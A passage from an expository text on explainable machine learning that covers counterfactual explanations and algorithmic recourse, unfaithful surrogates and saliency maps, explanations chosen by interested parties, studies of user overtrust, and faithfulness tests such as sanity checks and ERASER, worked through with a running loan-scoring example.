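where x is the original case, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed case, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original. With a small λ, the best solution stays close to x and misses the target. The procedure therefore solves for x′, increases λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

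Any optimiser that can train the model can also do this search. The search holds fixed the model's internal numbers, which training adjusted to fit the data, and adjusts the input instead. The search can get stuck on a solution that is only better than those nearby, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

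MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. A $10,000 change in income counts for less in a population where incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to keep the number of changed features small. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, moving feature k by one MAD changes the score by the feature's weight times MADₖ, so the solution with the smallest total distance changes only the feature for which that product is largest. Squared differences would instead favour small changes to many features.

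Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would make the network predict an average grade. With plain squared differences, the answers included earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The search also gave race fractional values, so they ran it separately with race fixed at each of its two values and kept the closer solution. With the MAD distance, the search left earlier grade averages unchanged. For one white student, it raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9. For a Black student, it raised the score from 28 to 33.5 and also changed the student's race to white.

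That last answer is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the prediction didn't depend on race, because it describes only one way to change the outcome.

### Changes a person could make

The nearest case on the other side of the threshold may be impossible, or the applicant may be unable to bring it about. *Recourse* is a change that the affected person can make and that obtains the desired decision. Researchers have added several kinds of restriction to the search so that it finds recourse.

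Some restrictions keep the new case realistic. For a diabetes model, Wachter and colleagues kept every value within the range of the training data. A stricter rule allows only cases that are similar to many people in the data.

Others concern what the person can influence. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish features that never change, such as race, from features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance. A credit score belongs to neither group, because people can't set it directly but it changes when their salary or savings change. Fernández-Loría and colleagues handle such differences by assigning a cost to changing each feature. Their search can first try the changes that lower the model's score most per unit of cost, and a feature with infinite cost never appears in an explanation. If the loan applicant could pay down the cards in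 three months but would have to wait a year for the inquiries to lapse, reducing utilization would lower the score by 1.33 points per month and waiting out the inquiries would lower it by 0.21.

Karimi and colleagues' main objection is that changing one feature often changes others. In their example, a bank grants a loan if salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. A search that treats the two features as independent proposes a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30 percent of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. The *causal recourse* calculation has three steps:

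1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the applicant has $2,500 that the savings rule doesn't account for.
2. Apply the action, here a raise to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the bank's formula gives $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, not $25,000. Side effects can also work against a person. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy to higher ground because a model predicts a better yield there, but the lower temperature at that altitude cancels the gain. They prove that, in general, acting on a standard counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't influence any others.

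Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit data. The standard approach would have required one 32-year-old man to wait six years, while theirs would have required him to wait one year and borrow $800 less. For 50 refused applicants, the standard recommendations required on average 39 percent more effort with one type of model and 65 percent more with another. These figures depend on the causal model being right, and they had assumed its structure and estimated its equations from the same kind of data. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) acknowledges that the true causal model is unknown in practice, so such methods can at best recommend an action that works with high probability.

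Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. Accurate ones are difficult to build and to explain to the public, and an applicant checking a credit file for mistakes doesn't need one. If a credit bureau has recorded the wrong balance, correcting it doesn't change any other feature. Treating features as independent is therefore reasonable for that applicant, but much less reasonable for one planning what to do next.

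No single recommendation will suit everybody, so many methods return several. Wachter and colleagues get them by starting their search from different points. Returning several also shows that a change such as lower utilization is sufficient for approval but not necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a single type of sufficient reason for an individual case.

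### A way out or a warning

When a small change would flip a loan refusal, that can be good news for the applicant or a reason to distrust the decision. If the change is paying down a card, the applicant can get the loan by doing so. But a refusal that would flip if the card company had reported the balance on a different day of the month is *fragile*, because it depends on something that has little to do with whether the applicant will repay.

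The loan model can produce both from the same feature. Suppose the lender counts utilization of 50 percent or more as high. At 51 percent, the applicant scores 3.5, with a default probability of 97 percent. At 49 percent, the score is −0.5 and the probability is 38 percent. The first score looks far from the threshold, yet a two-point drop in utilization changes the decision. A score's distance from the threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much the case would have to change.

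For a model that is a weighted sum of features on comparable scales, the distance the case itself would have to move to reach the threshold is |s|/‖w‖, where s is the score's distance from the threshold and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The shorter this distance, the more easily measurement error can flip the decision. If every feature contains independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, a case at a distance of σ from the threshold has a 16 percent chance of ending up on the other side, and a case at 2σ has about a 2 percent chance.

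Distance from the threshold is less useful for judging recourse, which depends on how much effort a person needs to get a different outcome through features they can change. An applicant just above the threshold may have no recourse because the only features that could lower the score are fixed, while another who is far above it may need only to correct one wrong entry.

The difference is clearest in images. Researchers who study *adversarial perturbations* look for the smallest change to a picture that makes a classifier change its answer. The change is often barely visible, and it gives a patient nothing to act on. Wachter and colleagues called it essentially a counterfactual. They suggested that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable as explanations for images.

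A decision that a tiny adversarial change can flip may still withstand ordinary noise. In a picture with 10,000 pixels, random noise of size σ in each pixel has a total length of about 100σ, but only about σ of that lies in the direction that changes a weighted-sum model's score. Noise therefore typically needs about a hundred times the total length of the most effective adversarial change to move the score as much. The adversarial result matters most when somebody has a motive to manipulate the image.

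Recourse can be fragile, because a search for the nearest approved case ends at the threshold. In Karimi and colleagues' example, the recommended salary of $85,000 brings the applicant exactly to the $225,000 threshold, so a raise to $84,900 would fall short. A more useful recommendation would include a margin, though the applicant would then have to make a larger change.

### Why similar people can get opposite advice

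Two people with almost identical files would expect almost identical advice. An explanation method is *robust* if a small change in the case never causes a sudden jump in the explanation. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method can, for every model, both be robust and always show people a way to the outcome they want.

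They treat an attribution as an arrow, with one number per feature. A counterfactual x′ also gives an arrow, x′ − x, which lists the change in each feature. Each person can change their features by at most a distance δ. A method is *recourse sensitive* if its arrow points towards a good enough outcome whenever one lies within that distance. The arrow can have any length, but it can't be zero if the person needs to move. If no good enough outcome is within reach, the arrow may point anywhere.

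According to the theorem, for any δ and any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. The theorem excludes only trivial goals, such as one that everyone has already reached, and requires a large enough space of possible cases to construct such a model.

The idea of the proof is easy to see in one of Fokkema and colleagues' examples, a system that accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let x be the background's brightness minus the person's, and say the system accepts the picture if x² is at least 1. The user can change x by up to 1.5.

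- At x = −0.8 the user has to darken the background. Lightening it until x = 1 would take a change of 1.8, which is out of reach, so the arrow must be negative.
- At x = 0.8 the user has to lighten the background, so the arrow must be positive.
- Between −0.5 and 0.5 either works, so the arrow may have either sign, but it may not be zero.

A robust method's arrow can't jump from negative to positive, so it must pass through zero somewhere between the first case and the second. But the sign can change only in the middle range, where zero is not allowed.

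On this model, every method therefore either gives advice that jumps between nearly identical inputs or gives some users no advice. The nearest counterfactual always offers recourse, but its advice switches from lightening the background at x = 0.01 to darkening it at x = −0.01. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, never jumps, but it gives 2x, which is zero for a picture with no contrast, where the user most needs advice. When Fokkema and colleagues tried such a picture, the maps from LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods were all flat, so none of them showed the user what to change.

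The theorem shows only that problematic models exist. If the set of approved cases is convex (every point on a straight line between two approved cases is also approved), each refused person has a unique nearest approved case, and the counterfactual changes smoothly from person to person. Linear models meet this condition. But adding one squared feature can be enough to cause the conflict, and Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most decision trees and neural networks. Exact ties between two nearest cases are rare, but anyone close to a tie has a near neighbour who gets very different advice.

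Fokkema and colleagues put recourse before stability, which seems right, since stable advice that doesn't work is useless. They also suggest giving several answers. The conflict between the two goals comes largely from requiring a single answer where there are two good ones. "Lighten or darken the background" is correct throughout the middle range, and a user who leaves that range still has one of the two options.

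### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that even a correct counterfactual may be poor advice, because an action that changes one feature may also change others. An applicant who is told to earn more can change jobs, but this resets their length of employment. If the model also uses that feature, the lender may refuse again. Waiting for a raise at the same job improves both features, so the applicant may need less extra income than the explanation stated. An applicant who doesn't know that length of employment counts has no basis for choosing between changing jobs and waiting.

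The scale on which a method compares features is also partly arbitrary. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders with different data. Because of that difference, one treats $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year of employment, and the other treats $10,000 as equivalent. If an applicant could qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year at work, the first lender's method would recommend the extra year and the second's the extra income, even if their models were identical. The applicant cares about the actual burden of each change, which differs from person to person and depends on things the lender doesn't know. For example, someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one to improve a credit application.

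Following a recommendation can also backfire if the model isn't *monotonic*, meaning that moving a feature in the recommended direction may first help and then hurt. If a model favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five, an applicant who waits too long could be worse off. Loans also come with different interest rates, so the change that gets an applicant an expensive loan may be quite different from the one that gets a cheap loan, and a lender could choose to explain whichever is more profitable.

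Barocas and colleagues also warn that presenting the easiest change can mislead applicants about the decision. If a refusal depended largely on something the applicant can't alter, a method that searches for easy changes will leave it out, and the applicant may conclude that the outcome was under their control. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know about the omitted factor.

Causal recourse answers the first objection to the extent that the causal model is right. The lender can impose monotonicity when it builds the model. Offering several options lets applicants use what they know about their own lives, without the lender having to collect that information. But disclosing more options reveals more of the model, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms will accept this. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) propose a compromise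 in which people may test a limited number of changes of their own. The proposal is meant for people who want to challenge a decision, but it would also help those who want to plan.

### When the lender retrains the model

Recourse takes time and lenders regularly retrain their models, so the closest change may not be the one most likely to still work when the applicant reapplies. Suppose the loan applicant pays down the cards, which brings the score to −0.5 under the original model. If retraining has raised the model's constant from −6 to −5, the score is now 0.5 and the lender refuses again. An applicant who had instead cleared the delinquency and the inquiries would score −1 under the retrained model and get the loan.

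Models that are about equally accurate can still disagree about individuals. A lender could have chosen any of them, and advice that works for one may fail for another. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) presents a method that looks for the change whose worst result across these models is as good as possible, within a fixed limit on how much may change. In each round, the method finds a good change for a weighted mixture of the models, then gives more weight to the models under which that change does worst. The models may be of different types, such as neural networks and decision trees.

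In many of the tests on six data sets, the method found changes that worked for all the models. But requiring a change to work for a more diverse set of models could reduce the success rate substantially, and in some cases no change works for every model. *ElliCE* (2026) similarly approximates the whole region of near-equally good models by an ellipsoid and searches for a change that works for every model in it. Such methods protect applicants only against the models they consider, and a recession that changes who repays could produce a model outside that set.

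Recourse can also stop working when many people follow the advice and the model then learns from their data. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers and has found that good candidates often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. A degree makes people better engineers, but GitHub activity is mostly a result of being a good engineer, and simple tools can fake it. If rejected applicants inflate their activity, it stops predicting skill, the next model gives it no weight, and those applicants are rejected again.

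König and colleagues tested this in simulations and with a model of college admissions based on real data. They retrained each model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. In the admissions case, those people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 percent under both standard counterfactuals and ordinary causal recourse. It did not fall when the method recommended only changes that improve a person's actual qualification. König and colleagues had made changing a symptom take less effort than improving the qualification itself, which ensured that the first two methods would recommend it, so the result shows how bad the problem can get but not how often it occurs.

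Even good advice can fail. In another of their examples, 55 percent of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts them all. It rejects the less independent workers, who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. They then get degrees, but this qualifies only 18 percent of them. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, just 43 percent of people with degrees and GitHub activity are qualified, and the updated model rejects everyone in that group, including people who already had degrees. König and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain assumptions about the unobserved causes, but an employer would struggle to verify those assumptions.

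Wachter and colleagues proposed a legal remedy, also discussed by Barocas and colleagues, that treats a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant makes the stated change, the lender has to grant the loan, whatever the current model's output. This moves the risk of retraining from the applicant to the lender, who decides when to retrain and is better able to bear the risk. But the lender would also have to keep the promise to people who changed a number without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by moving a card balance to a relative who doesn't report it. A lender bound by its advice would therefore have good reason to recommend only changes that reduce the risk of default, as König and colleagues advise.

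## Why a plausible explanation can be unfaithful

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual, but most people who receive an explanation can't run it. A refused applicant, a judge or a doctor can usually assess only whether the explanation makes sense.

Jacovi and Goldberg show how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A developer can train a separate program on explanations people have written, then use it to generate reasons for each of the model's outputs. These will sound reasonable because the program learned from human reasons, but nothing in the training ties them to what the model computed. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the danger, a judge sees a reoffending score with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to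 discount it.

### What human approval measures

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people to rate them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that these ratings measure only plausibility. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a person would have to know how the model reached its output, and someone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with reasons chosen by experts doesn't measure faithfulness either, because the experts choose the reasons the model ought to have used. If a model refuses a loan because of a misspelled address, a faithful explanation has to name the misspelling, and an expert would rate it lower for doing so.

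An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with what the model used.

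A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation, and concludes that pursuing it is an ethical issue. A company that chooses its explanation method by user ratings is selecting for persuasive explanations, even if it doesn't intend to.

### A surrogate that names the wrong feature

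An explanation can correctly predict what the model does and still be unfaithful, though prediction seems to be a better test than plausibility. If the explanation is a surrogate, a developer can run it alongside the model and measure how often the two agree, which researchers call *fidelity*. Even if they agree every time, the surrogate may be using a feature that the model doesn't use.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applicants from two postcodes, North and South. Everyone from North earns more than $50,000, and everyone from South earns less. The lender's model refuses everyone from South and ignores income. A surrogate that refuses anyone earning less than $50,000 makes the same decision in all 1,000 cases.

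| Applicant | In the data? | Model (uses postcode) | Surrogate (uses income) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North, $70,000 | yes | approval | approval |
| South, $30,000 | yes | refusal | refusal |
| South, $70,000 | no | refusal | approval |
| North, $30,000 | no | approval | refusal |

If better-paid people move to South, or a large employer in North closes, applicants like those in the last two rows will appear, and the surrogate will be wrong about all of them. If a refused applicant from South relied on the surrogate, they could get a raise to $70,000, reapply from the same address and be refused again. An auditor who relied on it would think the lender was applying an ordinary income criterion when it was refusing everyone from the South neighbourhood.

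Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that such explanations exist, using a model of the same kind. The model uses one of two perfectly correlated features and the explanation uses the other, so their predictions never differ on the data. Collecting more data from the same population wouldn't reveal the difference. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect, either. If 20 of the 1,000 applicants were exceptions, the surrogate's fidelity would still be 98 percent, and those 20 disagreements would be the only evidence of which feature the model uses.

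A surrogate can also make a model look worse than it is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a surrogate could predict many of the model's outputs from race and give the impression that the model uses it. This is one of the issues in the dispute over COMPAS. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. In the postcode example, it is accurate to say, as a summary, that the lender mostly refuses people with low incomes, even though low income is not why it refused the applicant.

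### Answers about people who don't exist

In the example, running the model on a high earner from South shows whether it uses postcode or income, because the model's rule is known and covers every case. A model that learned from data had no such person in its training set, so its output may depend mostly on how that type of model fills gaps in the data. LIME and the marginal version of SHAP can depend on many queries of this kind.

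A common way to measure how much a model relies on a feature is to shuffle that feature's values among all the people in the data and see how much worse the predictions become. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives an extreme case in which the features include pregnancy and gender. Shuffling pregnancy then makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Shuffling can also create retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, as *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) points out.

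Hooker and Mentch also showed how this distorts the results. They generated data in which only one feature affected the outcome, while a second feature had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 200 such cases. The forest came fairly close to the true pattern where there were data. But many of the cases that shuffling creates fall in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. Each tree's prediction there came from whichever cluster of data its splits happened to connect to that corner, so the irrelevant feature appeared to matter.

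In a larger simulation with ten features, random forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three others with the same true effect, and often above a feature whose effect was 20 percent larger. Linear models kept the correct order because they extend the same pattern everywhere.

These rankings are faithful to the forest in one sense, because its predictions do change with the irrelevant feature in regions with no data, but they misrepresent how the forest treats people who could exist.

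Borgonovo and colleagues propose keeping the altered cases realistic. One of their methods predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the part that the others can't predict. This reduces the problem, but it measures only the information that a feature doesn't share with the rest. In the postcode example, income predicts postcode perfectly, which leaves nothing to shuffle, so postcode would get an importance of zero even though it decides every case. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends interpreting dependent features jointly. An applicant would then be told that the decision depended on postcode or income and that the data can't separate the two, which is less satisfying but true.

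### Heat maps that resemble the picture

With images, an explanation can look right simply because it resembles the image. Take a row of five pixels with brightness 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, and two models that each compute a weighted sum of the pixels. One model gives every pixel a weight of 1. The other gives the two bright pixels a weight of 1 and the three dark ones a weight of 9. With a black image as the reference, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, so both models get the map 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, which is identical to the image.

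This map is a copy of the picture. It correctly divides up the difference between this image and a black one, since black pixels can't contribute to that difference. But a viewer would probably conclude that both models rely mainly on the two bright stripes, when one of the models is nine times as sensitive to the dark pixels.

Rudin observes that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, whatever class they are supposed to explain. In one example, a photograph of a dog produces nearly the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Rudin objects to the habit of publishing maps only for the correct label, because the dog's outline looks like a good reason to answer "husky" unless readers also see the map for "flute". Randomisation tests check for the same fault by scrambling a model and seeing whether its maps change.

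### True reasons that leave out the deciding one

A list of reasons can mislead even if everything on it is true. The applicant in the loan example has all four features and a score of 3.5. Suppose the notice has room for two reasons, and the lender picks the features with the two largest Shapley values, measured against a clean file. The notice then lists the past delinquency and the inquiries. Both are in the file, and they raised the score by 3 and 2.5 points.

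But an applicant with only the two problems on the notice would score −0.5 and get the loan. The combination of short history and high utilization pushes this applicant over the threshold. It adds 4 points, more than either reason on the notice, but the Shapley calculation splits it into two shares of 2, and neither is large enough to appear on the notice.

The applicant is unlikely to notice the omission, because anyone who checks the credit file will find the delinquency and the inquiries, which seem to confirm the explanation. To discover what was left out, someone would have to run the model on a file that contains only the listed problems, as some removal tests do.

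Saliency maps are also incomplete because, as Rudin points out, knowing which part of an image influenced a network's output doesn't reveal how the network used it. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung has to guess what the model detected there, and will naturally guess something medically sensible.

### Reasons chosen by an interested party

All of these errors can occur even when everyone is honest. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when the party giving the explanation has something to lose. It calls a setting *cooperative* if everyone involved wants the same thing, as when developers debug their own model, and *adversarial* if their interests conflict, as when a bank refuses a customer who may want to challenge the refusal.

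They argue that any explanation of a complex model depends on the choice of method, settings, reference data and the model itself. When a bank explains a refusal, it makes all of these choices, so it can pick the explanation that suits its interests from many defensible ones. The customer can't show that the explanation is wrong, because there is no uniquely correct one to compare it with.

Bordt and colleagues ran several small experiments to show how much room these choices leave:

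- On German credit data with twenty features, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.
- For a typical applicant in the same data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another, although both models had made the same decision.
- On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a case on which they agreed.
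- In a constructed example with two population groups, changing the reference from a person's own group to the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

In the loan example, three reasonable references led to three different top reasons. A lender could choose among them without saying anything false. One that wanted to avoid a dispute might well prefer "past delinquency", which is documented in the file, to "short credit history", which could raise questions about how it treats young applicants.

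Human experts also choose which reasons to give. Bordt and colleagues think people trust experts partly because they deal with them repeatedly, so an expert who gives bad explanations eventually loses that trust. A bank often explains a refusal in a single exchange, so it has less reason to be forthcoming. A dishonest provider can even produce explanations that hide a model's reliance on a protected trait.

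Bordt and colleagues advise an outside examiner who can run the model to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups. An experiment by El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, supports this advice. They trained a language model to classify cases from the European Court of Human Rights, then trained another version with a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty didn't reduce the disparities between demographic groups, but it changed the explanations. In all five training runs, the words that SHAP picked out became less able to support the prediction on their own. An auditor who inferred a change in fairness from the change in explanations would have been wrong.

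Direct testing helps a regulator more than an applicant, who can't run the model but still needs a reason. A regulator could limit the lender's freedom by prescribing a method and a reference in advance. But the lender would still choose the model, and Bordt and colleagues doubt an examiner could show that one accurate model was a worse choice than another.

### How readily people trust a wrong explanation

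Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 41 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. The model predicted whether defendants would flee or reoffend, and it used race and gender. Each student saw either the model or one of three explanations of it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1 percent said yes. Of those who saw an explanation that matched 98.2 percent of the model's decisions but mentioned neither race nor gender, 88 percent said yes.

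Each group had only about ten students, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Their written comments suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender and were reassured when they didn't find them. This is a sensible way to check a model, and it failed only because they were checking an explanation instead of the model itself.

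People may also trust an explanation simply because one is given. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones. In another study it cites, people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and didn't judge each one by its content. Training doesn't reliably prevent misplaced trust. The paper also reports that professionals misread and over-trusted tools such as SHAP, and that explanations failed to help clinicians recognise a biased model.

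The type of explanation that misleads people most seems to depend on their experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, text explanations were the most misleading type for people without AI experience, misleading them in 73.3 percent of cases. Text misled people with experience in 36.9 percent of cases, and bar charts misled them most often, at 59.0 percent.

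The evidence on whether explanations make people accept wrong answers is mixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and each condition had 25 participants. Participants who saw only the answer accepted it 57.3 percent of the time. Those who also saw an explanation arguing that the answer was correct accepted it 66.0 percent of the time.

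Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures support "persuasive" better than "not informative". With these explanations, acceptance of correct answers rose from 60.9 to 75.0 percent, while the accuracy figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 53 to 58 percent. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3 percent, when participants saw no explanation. Arguments for and against the answer worked better than one-sided ones. Participants who saw both accepted no more answers than those who saw no explanation, but they judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, compared with 53.8 percent.

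### When an approximate explanation is good enough

Problems like these lead Afroogh and colleagues to the radical conclusion that explaining complex models to end users is a mistaken goal. They argue that any explanation simple enough for users to understand would be inaccurate. They also object to surrogates on logical grounds. If a surrogate captures the model completely, the model is no longer a black box and the surrogate is unnecessary. If it doesn't, a third model is needed to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on.

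The dilemma is unconvincing. Someone who uses an incomplete explanation needs to know where it fails, but they can learn that without another surrogate. An explanation can also be accurate without being complete. "The lender never refuses anyone with low utilization" is short, easy to understand and exactly true of the loan model, although it leaves out most of the formula.

The more practical part of the criticism is more convincing. Explanations rarely come with a statement of where they fail. Afroogh and colleagues note that surrogates tend to be less accurate near the threshold, where people most need an explanation. For the loan model, LIME's wide surrogate, −7 + 3D + 2.5Q + 2H + 2U, gives the wrong decision for four of the sixteen possible applicants. All four are among the five whose true scores lie within a point of the threshold.

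Jacovi and Goldberg accept that strictly faithful explanations will probably never exist, since any approximation loses information and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or group of cases, and whether that is enough for the purpose. The LIME surrogate is faithful enough for some questions but not others. It gives the exact effect of a delinquency on the score for all sixteen applicants. For a short history it gives 2 points, which is wrong for all of them, because the true effect is either 4 or 0.

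Debugging is the clearest case where an approximation is enough, and even Afroogh and colleagues grant its value there. When LIME suggested that a text classifier relied on words from message headers, a developer could delete the headers and see whether the outputs changed. If LIME was wrong, the developer lost only a little time. Bordt and colleagues add scientific discovery, where researchers can take a hypothesis from an explanation and test it by other means. They also include medical diagnosis to some extent, because the developer and the doctor both want the patient to get the right treatment. But that shared aim doesn't give the doctor a way to check the heat map.

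A refused applicant usually doesn't share the interests of whoever gives the explanation and has no way to check it. An applicant who acts on the wrong reason could spend a year correcting something that would never have changed the decision.

Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts verify that a system works, as clinical trials did for acetaminophen long before anyone fully understood how it relieves pain. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a lender or hospital should use a model at all. But a refused applicant couldn't use a lender's good average record to work out which entry in the credit file to check for a mistake.

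## How faithfulness is tested, and why the tests disagree

A developer or auditor who can run the model can alter it or its inputs and check whether the results fit the explanation, rather than judging the explanation by how reasonable it sounds. Nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare the explanation with, so each test checks something that should hold if the explanation is faithful. Researchers have proposed many such tests, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

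### Scrambling the model

If everything a model has learned is replaced with random numbers, explanations of its outputs should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built a test on this idea:

1. Make a saliency map E for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
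3. Continue layer by layer towards the input, until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Measure how much each new map E′ resembles the original, for example by the rank correlation ρ = corr(rank E, rank E′). This is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested the methods on a network trained with shuffled labels. The network memorised over 95 percent of those labels but could only guess on new images. If a method gives the same map for a network trained on real diagnoses of CT scans and for one trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map can't be showing how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

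Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the comparison between maps includes plus and minus signs. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began when they were included. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several layers had been scrambled. The outline survives because black pixels get zero even when the weights are meaningless, as in the row of five pixels in the previous section. A viewer who sees only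 the strength of each pixel could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that swapped the loan model's coefficients, giving delinquency 2.5 and inquiries 3, would respond to every change in the model and still be wrong. Failing isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. On images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed.

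### Removing or keeping the named features

Most other tests leave the model alone and change the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text data sets for comparing explanations, proposed two measures that are now standard. If R is the set of features that the explanation names and s is the model's score for the original output, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

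sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the named features are removed. A large drop suggests that those features mattered, so a high number is good. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the named features are kept. A small drop suggests that they are enough to produce the output, so a low number is good.

DeYoung and colleagues use probabilities for s, but log-odds make the loan example easier to follow. In this example, removing a feature means giving it the value from a clean file. The applicant's score is 3.5, and a two-feature explanation could name any of six pairs. Because H and U are interchangeable in the formula, the six pairs give only four different results.

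| Features named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency drop (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D and Q | −2 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| D and U (or H) | −3.5 | 7 | −3 | 6.5 |
| Q and U (or H) | −3 | 6.5 | −3.5 | 7 |
| H and U | −0.5 | 4 | −2 | 5.5 |

Delinquency and utilization are the best pair of reasons by comprehensiveness, but delinquency and inquiries are the best pair by sufficiency. The tests disagree because utilization and short history have a joint effect of 4 points. Removing utilization alone eliminates all 4 points, but keeping utilization without short history preserves none of them. Naming both utilization and short history scores worst on comprehensiveness, because once one is removed, removing the other has no further effect.

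If s is the decision instead of the score, the tests no longer conflict, but they also give every pair the same result. Removing any of the six pairs gets the applicant the loan, and no pair alone leads to a refusal. A refusal requires short history, high utilization and at least one of the other two features. A notice limited to two reasons therefore can't give this applicant a sufficient explanation, whichever features the lender picks.

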